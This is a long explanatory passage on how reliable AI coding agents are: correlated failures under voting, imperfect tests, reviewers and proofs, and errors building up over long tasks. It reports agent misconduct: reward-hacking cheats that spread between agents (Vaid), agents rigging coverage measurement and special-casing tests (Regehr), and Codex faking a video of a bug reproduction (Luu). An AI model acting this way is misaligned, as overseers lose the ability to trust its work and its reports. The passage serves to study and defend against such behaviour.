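The result is less impressive given how unevenly the failures are distributed. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average (218 of 387 failures). Without it, the average would be 173. Voting easily corrects such a program's failures, because two sound programs outvote it almost every time.

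Voting does little to correct the circle mistake. If two of the three programs contain it, they outvote the third, and the vote fails on all 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 votes, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed on an average of 416 inputs, so most of them failed on all 419. The chance of a flawless result rose only from 56% with one program to 68% with three. If the programs had failed independently, the average vote would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs.

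Voting among three programs protects a developer reasonably well against picking an unusually bad one, but poorly against a mistake that many agents make. One extra acceptance test with three points almost in a line could have exposed the circle mistake in every program that had it.

The experiment covers only one small specification. Each combination of model, harness and language had only one attempt, so the experiment can't show how often the same agent would repeat its own mistake.

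### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied many more problems and did run each model repeatedly. They had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems that were neither trivial nor hopeless for current models. They used five programming languages and three styles of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution, and generated five programs for each combination. As in the older experiments, they first removed the programs that failed a few basic tests, about 41% of the total.

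They measured reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or a majority vote, passed every test. The average was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. They also calculated how reliable each vote would have been if its programs had failed the same number of tests but independently of each other. A vote of five achieved 0.44 of the improvement calculated for independent failures, which implies that five independent programs would have reached about 0.95.

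The result depended mostly on whether the programs came from different models.

| What the five programs had in common | Share of the independent gain, if the same | If different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The 0.24 is important because running one agent several times is the easiest way to add redundancy. Doing so gave less than a quarter of the benefit expected if the runs were independent. Asking the model to be more creative barely helped.

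Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. These are also the cases a hurried developer is most likely to leave out of the tests.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems, and found that programs with different failures often had the same underlying fault. In one problem, programs had to determine whether certain values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs sampled for this problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. Knight and Leveson had found the reverse: unrelated faults caused failures on the same inputs. Judging how different two programs are therefore requires comparing both their code and their failures.

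Choosing a better model helped more than voting. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The models that failed together least often were also among the stronger ones, so a team could still gain by looking for good models with different weaknesses.

None of the 12 models was at the frontier in 2026, and newer ones would solve many of these problems outright. But Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a favorable case for independent mistakes, because each problem has a precise description and one right answer, while ordinary software adds the risk that every agent misreads the same vague request.

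### Pairing people's programs with models' programs

If models tend to share weaknesses with other models, a person may be a better partner for a model than another model would be. Almeida and colleagues tested this on three old contest problems, using thousands of human solutions written before language models existed and 24,800 attempts per problem by 14 models. They left out programs that failed every test, and the remaining pools varied widely in quality.

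| Share of the remaining programs that passed every test | People | Commercial models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 52% | 96% | 49% |
| Factors and Factorials | 74% | 12% | 32% |
| Factovisors | 59% | 76% | 16% |

People and commercial models found different problems hard. On the problem "Factors and Factorials", the researchers suspect that many model-written programs had sound logic but didn't print the answer in exactly the required format.

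The 3n+1 problem gives two whole numbers and asks for the longest sequence that a certain rule produces from any starting number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, people's programs failed about 43% of the time and commercial models' programs about 2.5%. The test cases pair every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of them. The likely mistake is therefore assuming that the smaller number always comes first. Thousands of people seem to have made it separately, and so did many of the open-weight models.

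Almeida and colleagues then paired programs and counted a failure only if both were wrong on the same input. This criterion suits a safety system in which either program can trigger a shutdown. It is more lenient than a vote, which can't settle which of two disagreeing programs is right. The next table shows how many times more often a single program failed than a pair. For each row, the team discarded the worst programs until the average failure rate fell to the level shown.

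| Problem and average failure rate | Two by people | Two by models | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

The mixed pairs did best in both rows, as Littlewood and Miller's model predicts for authors with different weaknesses. In some other comparisons on 3n+1, they did better than independent programs would, because the model-written program was less likely to fail on inputs where the human-written one failed than on other inputs. But on Factovisors, the mixed pairs were hundreds of times worse than independent programs would be.

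The large numbers in the table come from programs the team selected using the results of all the tests, which a developer doesn't have. Before this selection, pairing a person's program with a model's made failures about 2 to 15 times rarer, depending on the problem. Some of the most extreme ratios also mean very little. On 3n+1, pairing people with open-weight models gave an improvement ratio of more than 2.9 million, but the team explains that almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

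Raising the temperature made model-written programs more different from one another, but fewer of them were usable. On the Factovisors problem, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964 as the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.5. Temperature had no effect on how well a model's program complemented a person's.

This is encouraging for teams in which a person writes one version and an agent writes another, but few teams work that way. Programmers now often write code with a model's help, so their mistakes may be more like the model's than the mistakes of the people in this study were.

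### Repeatable and random errors

Another way to ask how much voting can help is to divide an agent's errors into those it repeats and those that vary from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, do this with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average. For a test that an agent fails with probability θ, the squared bias is θ² and the variance is θ(1 − θ), which add up to θ. The squared bias therefore equals the chance that two separate runs both fail in Eckhardt and Lee's model. In the earlier example, where 5% of tasks are hard, about three-quarters of the agent's errors are repeatable.

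Averaging answers from several runs reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, a 2025 model, on difficult multiple-choice science questions. When they averaged the probabilities the model gave to each option, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and the bias did not change. Programs can't be averaged this way, and a majority vote can make a frequent error almost certain, but the limit is similar in that more runs don't remove the bias.

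Their main finding was that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among coding agents on SWE-bench, too, runs that took more actions than usual for a given task had a larger random share of errors, although they scored about as well as shorter runs. On long tasks, then, a second run may be more likely to fail in a different way. This offers some hope for redundancy, since tests and votes would have more varied results to choose from.

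This finding seems to conflict with that of Nogueira and colleagues, who found that programs from one model agreed most on the hardest inputs. But they studied unusual inputs to short programs, and Hägele and colleagues studied long runs, so both findings could be true. A slip in the fortieth command of a run may not recur in other runs, even if a wrong idea about geometry will reappear in all of them.

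A developer can take advantage of the randomness of errors only if each attempt starts from the same state. This is easy with unreleased code, but Hägele and colleagues consider it impractical for actions in the world, because the system usually can't be reset between attempts.

### Errors that pass from one agent to another

In all these experiments the programs' authors worked separately. Agents in a team often read one another's code, so a mistake can also spread by example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way.

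Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions told agents not to write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer only for that input.

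When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The harness labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. A majority vote in a team with an accepted cheat in its record would therefore choose the cheat.

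The experiments support two possible explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the label as permission, since they copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected. They may also have kept copying rejected cheats because the record shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it.

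Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabeled work from six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In these networks, none of the agents cheated on the second problem.

Early warnings worked well. In one experiment, a teammate's cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

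The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the other results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the percentages may not apply to other agents. Every problem contained a test that agents could pass only by cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often such cheats arise and spread in ordinary projects is still unknown.

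Part of the remedy is to keep agents whose answers will be compared from seeing one another's work until they have finished, as Knight and Leveson did with their students. Separation won't remove a mistake that all the agents bring from training, but it prevents one agent's mistake from spreading to the others. For teams that need to share code as they go, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see.

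## How well tests, reviewers and proofs catch wrong code

When most of an agent's attempts share a mistake, a majority vote will choose the mistake, but a good test can still find the one attempt that is right. In software engineering, an oracle is anything that decides whether a program's output is right, such as a test suite, an older program that people already trust, or a proof checker. In a memory chip, a few gates can detect a damaged word, and they seldom fail. Oracles for an agent's code are usually much less reliable.

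### What an imperfect check lets through

Suppose an agent writes a correct program 80% of the time, and a test suite passes every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, all 800 correct ones pass, and so do 20 of the 200 wrong ones. The developer accepts these 820 programs, and 2.4% of them are wrong. If the agent is correct only 20% of the time, the same tests pass 200 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, so 29% of the accepted programs are wrong.

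In general, if the agent is right with probability p and the tests pass a share f of wrong programs, the wrong share of accepted code is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

Running the agent again after a failed test doesn't lower this share, because each new attempt has the same chances as the last. It only makes it more likely that the developer ends up with a program at all. With one attempt at each of 100 requests, the weaker agent delivers 28 programs, 8 of them wrong. If it keeps trying until something passes, it delivers 100 programs, about 29 of them wrong. (An agent that reads the error message may do better next time, which is a separate matter.)

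Retrying can make accepted code worse on average, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time on half of its tasks and 20% of the time on the other half. With one attempt per task, 9% of accepted programs are wrong. If it retries until every task has a passing program, the figure rises to 15.5%, because most of the extra programs are for the hard tasks.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs that pass their tests are still wrong, using short Python exercises. They had models write many programs for each exercise, then ran those that passed the original tests against a much larger set. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the larger set more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Much of the effect came from a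 minority of exercises with poor tests.

Stroebl and his co-authors also assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero. In the example above, the weaker agent delivers 80 wrong programs for every 200 right ones, so it is worth using only if the harm from a wrong program is less than 2.5 times the benefit of a right one. For the stronger agent, the limit is 40 times.

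These models are long obsolete, but the arithmetic still applies to newer ones. Checking is still useful. According to *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), theoretical work by Setlur and colleagues in 2025 found that methods with a check gain a lasting advantage as computation grows. But the share of wrong programs that the check accepts limits how much retries can help, so a developer who wants better code needs a better check or a better agent.

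### Building a stronger oracle

Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, argues that nobody can expect an agent to do well at anything that goes unchecked. His main example is the C compiler that Claude wrote. It had passed a large standard test suite, among other checks, but still had 34 serious bugs that his group's tools could easily find. Each case in a test suite covers one input, whereas the tools keep generating new programs to compile. Regehr thinks the bugs would not have survived if Claude had used the tools from the beginning. The compiler also contained elaborate code to speed up the programs it produced, but this code made very little difference. He guesses that Claude would have done much better with a tool that measured the speedup.

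Regehr's greatest success came from combining two opposing oracles. Compilers contain small functions that work out what must be true of a result before the program runs. For example, if two numbers both end in the bit 0, so does their sum. Such a function is sound if it never claims anything false, and precise if it claims as much as it can. A function that claims nothing is sound but useless, and precision is easy if the function is allowed to be wrong. When Regehr gave Codex tools for checking both properties, it wrote better functions than any he had seen in LLVM or in his group's earlier automated work.

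Agents given a single goal often meet it in a way that defeats its purpose. Regehr has seen them leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig the measurement of test coverage, and write special code for particular test cases. Using several oracles together leaves fewer such loopholes. But he knows of no good oracle for a program's architecture, and automated tools catch only some security flaws. The developer of JustHTML, a parser for web pages, had an agent write it against a large existing test suite. The tests couldn't detect the agent's poor design, so the developer had to guide it through a reorganization.

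Hardware companies have dealt with design faults, as well as bit flips, for decades. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) describes testing at Centaur, a processor company that kept roughly 1,000 machines running tests at all times for about 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80% of the machines generated new tests at random, and the rest repeated old ones. Engineers wrote almost no tests by hand and reviewed code only when someone wanted a second opinion, yet the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

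Luu thinks this method suits coding agents because they write more code than people can review, and he reports that it has worked on every kind of software he has tried. Centaur's testing is a closer precedent for agents than error-correcting memory, since Centaur was looking for design mistakes. The testing also took half the engineers and many machines.

Random tests still need an oracle. The online shop could generate thousands of orders and check that the tax on each equals the rate times the taxable amount. This check would catch a second tax charge in any currency, but someone would first have to specify which items are taxable.

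Agents can write the program that generates the tests, though not very well without guidance. In Luu's experience up to June 2026, an agent's first version finds real, often serious bugs in most projects within minutes, but it misses basic kinds of input that a person would include even in a hurry.

### The tests behind the benchmarks

Published success rates for coding agents also depend on tests. SWE-bench Verified was the usual standard until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. Software engineers had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an OpenAI model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those they audited.

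The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. For example, one test imported a function named "get_annotation", so a correct patch that used any other name failed. Other tests checked features that the description did not request.

The auditors picked tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% overstates the share of flawed tasks in the whole set. But the 82 flawed tasks they found alone make up 16% of the set, so some of the 57 tasks that none of PatchFusion's agents solved may have been unfair, not just hard.

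Passing a task had also become weaker evidence of skill. OpenAI found that, for some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recall the original fix or details of the task description, which they must have seen in training. This affects scores more than it affects comparisons between methods that use the same models.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewing engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Tests for programming contest problems can also miss wrong code. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed all of a benchmark's tests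 and then failed on a newly generated input.

Better tests are possible but take a lot of work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Developers who maintain well-known open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. They listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change, then tried to get a deliberately lazy or wrong solution past their own checks. They also wrote an unusual but correct solution to make sure it passed. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of wrong acceptances than on SWE-Bench Pro.

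Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. It also tests whether an agent can infer what a short, informal request leaves out. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place, the agent should find the same bug in similar code nearby. A solution with any fault that would block a merge scores zero, and the rest get a quality score. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 49.1%.

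No solution can score more than 100%, so at least 49% of Fable 5.2's solutions must have had no blocking faults. Some blocking faults don't affect what the program does. In the first version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 printed a long warning correctly but called the new warning function only for the first line. The solution failed because a later change to that function would not have applied to the other lines.

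### Tests written by the same agent

Most developers can't spend 40 hours on the tests for one change, so they often have the agent write them. Luu reports that people who care about quality find agents' default tests "somewhere between worthless and marginally useful". He adds that those impressed by the tests had mostly done very little testing before.

An agent can base its code and its tests on the same misunderstanding. If it assumes all orders are in dollars, it will probably test the tax fix only on orders in dollars.

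He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, deliberately produced such misunderstandings by adding a misleading sentence to the descriptions of programming tasks without changing what the programs had to do. A model then wrote 64 programs per task, along with tests to choose among them. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the largest open-weight model in the study, on one set of exercises.

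| | Original description | With the misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First program is right | 84% | 69% |
| Program chosen by the model's tests is right | 86% | 72% |
| At least one of the 64 programs is right | 91% | 84% |

When the task description included the misleading sentence, using tests to choose among 64 programs was only three points better than taking the first one, although the 64 included a correct program for 84% of the tasks. The model had written fewer tests whose inputs contradicted the sentence. When He and colleagues kept the same programs but removed the sentence from the instructions for writing tests, the tests led to fewer bad choices. Generating more programs or tests from the same description helped little.

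The models in this study were old and mostly small, and a stronger one might notice that something was wrong with the description. But the experiment supports having another agent write the tests without seeing the first agent's code or plan. (If the request itself is misleading, both agents may still misread it.)

Asking an agent to check its own finished work has also worked poorly. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) had an agent repeatedly review its patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 78% to 85% of the reviews left the code unchanged. Many of those patches must have been wrong, because eight attempts at each task, with different instructions, together solved only 305 of the 500 tasks.

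An easy safeguard is to also run a new test on the old code. A test for a bug should fail before the fix and pass afterwards, and one that passes both times has not detected the bug. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* gives such a test no credit, and FrontierCode requires the agent's tests to fail on the original code.

Luu's experience with Codex in mid-2025 shows that the harness has to run this comparison itself. He asked Codex which change had introduced a user interface bug. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and claimed to have confirmed it with a test. Luu asked for a video and received a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. When he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that Codex had faked the video by building an artificial browser environment that produced the expected failure.

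The video had the before-and-after pattern that a good test should have, but Codex controlled the environment in which it was made. That control matters even more when an agent acts directly on a live system. If the agent reports that a restart worked, its operators need to confirm this with monitoring tools that the agent can't change.

### What agents do with an error message

A check can also help an agent correct its work if the agent can use the result. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified the errors in 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written the programs for programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. For part of this collection, the models saw the results and had up to two more tries. The table shows what happened to three common compilation errors.

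| Error | Remained | Disappeared, but the program still failed tests | Program passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |

The models usually removed the reported error, but the program was rarely correct afterwards. A missing import takes one line to fix, while mismatched types often require changes in several places because other code uses the same values. Crashes were even harder to fix. For every kind, fewer than 10% of the programs ended up passing all the tests, and more than half still crashed or no longer compiled.

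Most of the models were small, and even the larger ones, such as GPT-4.1-mini, are well behind those of late 2026. They also had only two more tries and couldn't run commands to investigate. Regehr got far better results with Codex. The compiler functions it wrote on its own were only fairly good, but they became the best he had seen once it could run his checking tools. He recommends that a verification tool always give a short example of a failure, because a bare statement that the code couldn't be verified is much less useful to an agent.

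The programming language can also act as a check. Overflows, which occur when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, caused 44% of the crashes in Rust but less than 6% in each of the other three languages. Rust programs built for debugging stop at an overflow, whereas C, C++ and Java programs usually keep running with a wrong number. Nogueira and his co-authors suspect that many of the same mistakes go unnoticed in those languages.

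### Review by people and by models

Reviewers can notice faults that no test covers, such as a needlessly complicated design. How many they catch depends on what they are looking for. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat, but a missing feature may be harder to notice than blatant cheating.

The audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough comparison between agents working with a researcher and human engineers. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. They differed most on tests that covered too little, which the agents and researcher identified in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. If the engineers were right,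 the agents and researcher missed more than half of these cases. Neither group looked at tasks that the filter had not flagged.

Human review misses faults too. Cognition built many of its tasks from changes that open-source projects had already accepted, and its audits often found edge cases that those changes handled wrongly. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's model solution differs from the accepted change. An agent also found a security hole in one project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

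Repeating a review can help if the reviewers work separately. Luu found that having independent agents recheck a reported bug substantially reduced false alarms. Luu also found that giving the agents different roles, including a contrarian, worked better than asking the same question again.

But adding agents can also reduce the amount of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis patients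 among 100, a program that treated 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and nobody else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each part to a different agent. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and five points or less with two other models. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A model's results on its own, or in a team on one task, therefore don't predict how a team will do on another task.

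Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but on the recommender task they consistently explained part of it for only one model.

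Review by a separate agent, a fellow programmer agent or the manager agent did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file.

The experiment measured how teams chose between conflicting goals, not how many ordinary bugs they missed, and it used only Anthropic models. Still, a team that never runs the finished program will also miss ordinary bugs.

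### Proofs and wrong specifications

A formal proof covers every input. A person or an agent writes a mathematical specification and a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The checker can be small even if the program and the proof are very large, so it satisfies one of the conditions that make hardware error correction work. People don't need to read the proof or trust the agent that wrote it.

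Retrying works much better with a proof checker than with tests. Stroebl and colleagues use proof checkers as their example of a check that never accepts a wrong answer. If an agent has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof on each attempt, 300 separate attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the developer can trust any proof the checker accepts.

A proof guarantees only that the program meets the specification as written, and it assumes that the compiler and hardware behave as expected. Suppose the shop's specification says only that no order may be taxed twice. A program that never charges tax meets that specification and could be proved to do so, just as Regehr's empty function is sound. A better specification would require the right tax exactly once, but it might still omit refunds for past customers.

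Tests and reviews can also miss a mistake when the code and its tests rest on the same misunderstanding. Pandey, in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, describes an imagined case at the software company Salesforce. An agent misinterprets an ambiguous requirement early in a large change, and all its later work, including the tests, follows that interpretation. The build succeeds, the tests pass, the reviewer finds no major problem, and the team discovers the mistake only after merging the code.

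Pandey's team therefore has agents list their assumptions and open questions before writing code. At first the agents sent nearly every question to a person, even when the answer was in the code or its documentation. Now they must look up such answers and cite the evidence, and a person decides only what the evidence can't settle. The agents then turn each requirement into a test, confirm that it fails on the old code, and write the feature. Several agents review the result separately before comparing their findings. A final agent can reject work that passed the earlier checks, but it can't approve work that failed them.

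Pandey reports on two pieces of work done this way but doesn't say how many mistakes got through. One was a control for removing the link between a field in a mobile app and its source of data. The finished feature passed more than 4,500 tests, and only one question had reached a person, which was whether removing the link should clear the whole field or keep any fixed text in it. The team chose to clear the field. This contradicted an assumption in the draft specification, so the tests would have enforced the wrong behavior if nobody had asked. The agents had to change the specification and its tests before they could continue.

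## Whether errors build up over long tasks

In Pandey's imagined case, one early misreading spoiled all the work that followed. Small mistakes may also add up, even when an agent has understood the request. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting all 100 steps of a task right is 0.99^100, or 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 23,000.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently. An agent could instead make no mistakes on 90% of its tasks but get 10% of the steps wrong on the rest, perhaps because it misunderstood those tasks. It would still get 1% of all steps wrong, but it would complete about 90% of 100-step tasks without an error.

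The calculation also assumes that nobody fixes errors along the way. An agent that runs the tests after every edit might fix nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps would then leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one would again be about 90%.

### Task length and the chance of success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, and the agent usually takes much less.

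Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This is called a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/H).

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance at one day's work has a 25% chance at two days' work. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

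In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Ord's formula multiplies the 50% horizon by ln(p)/ln(0.5) to find the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p. By this formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks of about 2 minutes.

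METR publishes time horizons at 80% success but not at 99%, and the 80% horizons are shorter than a constant hazard rate predicts. In the table, the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, those for GPT-5 from *tdko's Shortform* (2025), and the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard is constant | METR's 80% horizon |
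|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.9 hours | a little over 1 hour |

The first difference is within the margin of error, but the later ones are harder to explain that way. METR's 95% interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even 5.3 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 1.7 hours.

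Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton's curve replaces t/H in the formula with (t/H)^k. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6. For the same 50% horizon, the new curve predicts higher success rates than a constant hazard on tasks longer than that horizon and lower rates on shorter ones.

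Results at high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve, as the next table shows for a 27-hour horizon. For METR's curve, the table uses an average slope from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), at which each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
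| METR's curve | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 2 seconds |

So 23 minutes is probably too high, but nobody knows by how much. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because METR's curve and the falling-hazard curve fit the data about equally well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

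Also, a smooth curve may not describe short tasks at all. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for the models. Two of the three estimates of the 99% horizon fall in that range.

The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 23-minute horizon could be anywhere from 10 to 54 minutes. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

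A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on individual tasks can vary widely. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This variation could make the overall hazard fall during a run even if the hazard within each task were constant, because the runs that survive longest are mostly on the easier tasks. It also limits how much retrying can help, because the model fails some tasks every time.

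Ordinary work may be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because Naam had to convert scores on another index into METR horizons and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

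### The price of a reliable chain

An agent's work can be checked during a long task. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked out what it takes to keep a long chain of steps correct when each step builds on the one before and an uncaught error lasts to the end.

Voting is the only option if the harness never learns whether a step was right. Its cost depends on the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. For a chain of n steps with a gap g and an acceptable failure probability d, Zhao and colleagues proved that on the hardest kind of task, any such method needs an average of at least

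n/(4g²) × ln(n/(8d))

model calls. Take 100 steps and a 1% chance of failure. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, each step needs at least 45 calls. At 55% and 45%, it needs at least 178. Halving the gap quadruples the cost, but making the chain longer adds little to the cost of each step, as with the lead that MAKER needed in the Towers of Hanoi.

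A perfect check after each step takes much less compute, because the harness can retry the step until it passes. If a step fails with probability e and a check takes c times as much compute as a model call, a chain of n steps takes as much compute as n(1 + c)/(1 − e) calls on average, so the compute per step no longer depends on the length of the chain. With a 5% error rate and a check that takes as much compute as a call, 100 steps take as much compute as about 211 calls, and the result contains no errors.

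With an imperfect check, errors still build up, but more slowly. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and the check accepts every right step and 10% of the wrong ones. About 0.5% of accepted steps are then wrong, so the chance that 100 accepted steps are all right is 59%, compared with 0.6% without a check. A second check of the same quality raises this to 95% if the two checks make mistakes independently.

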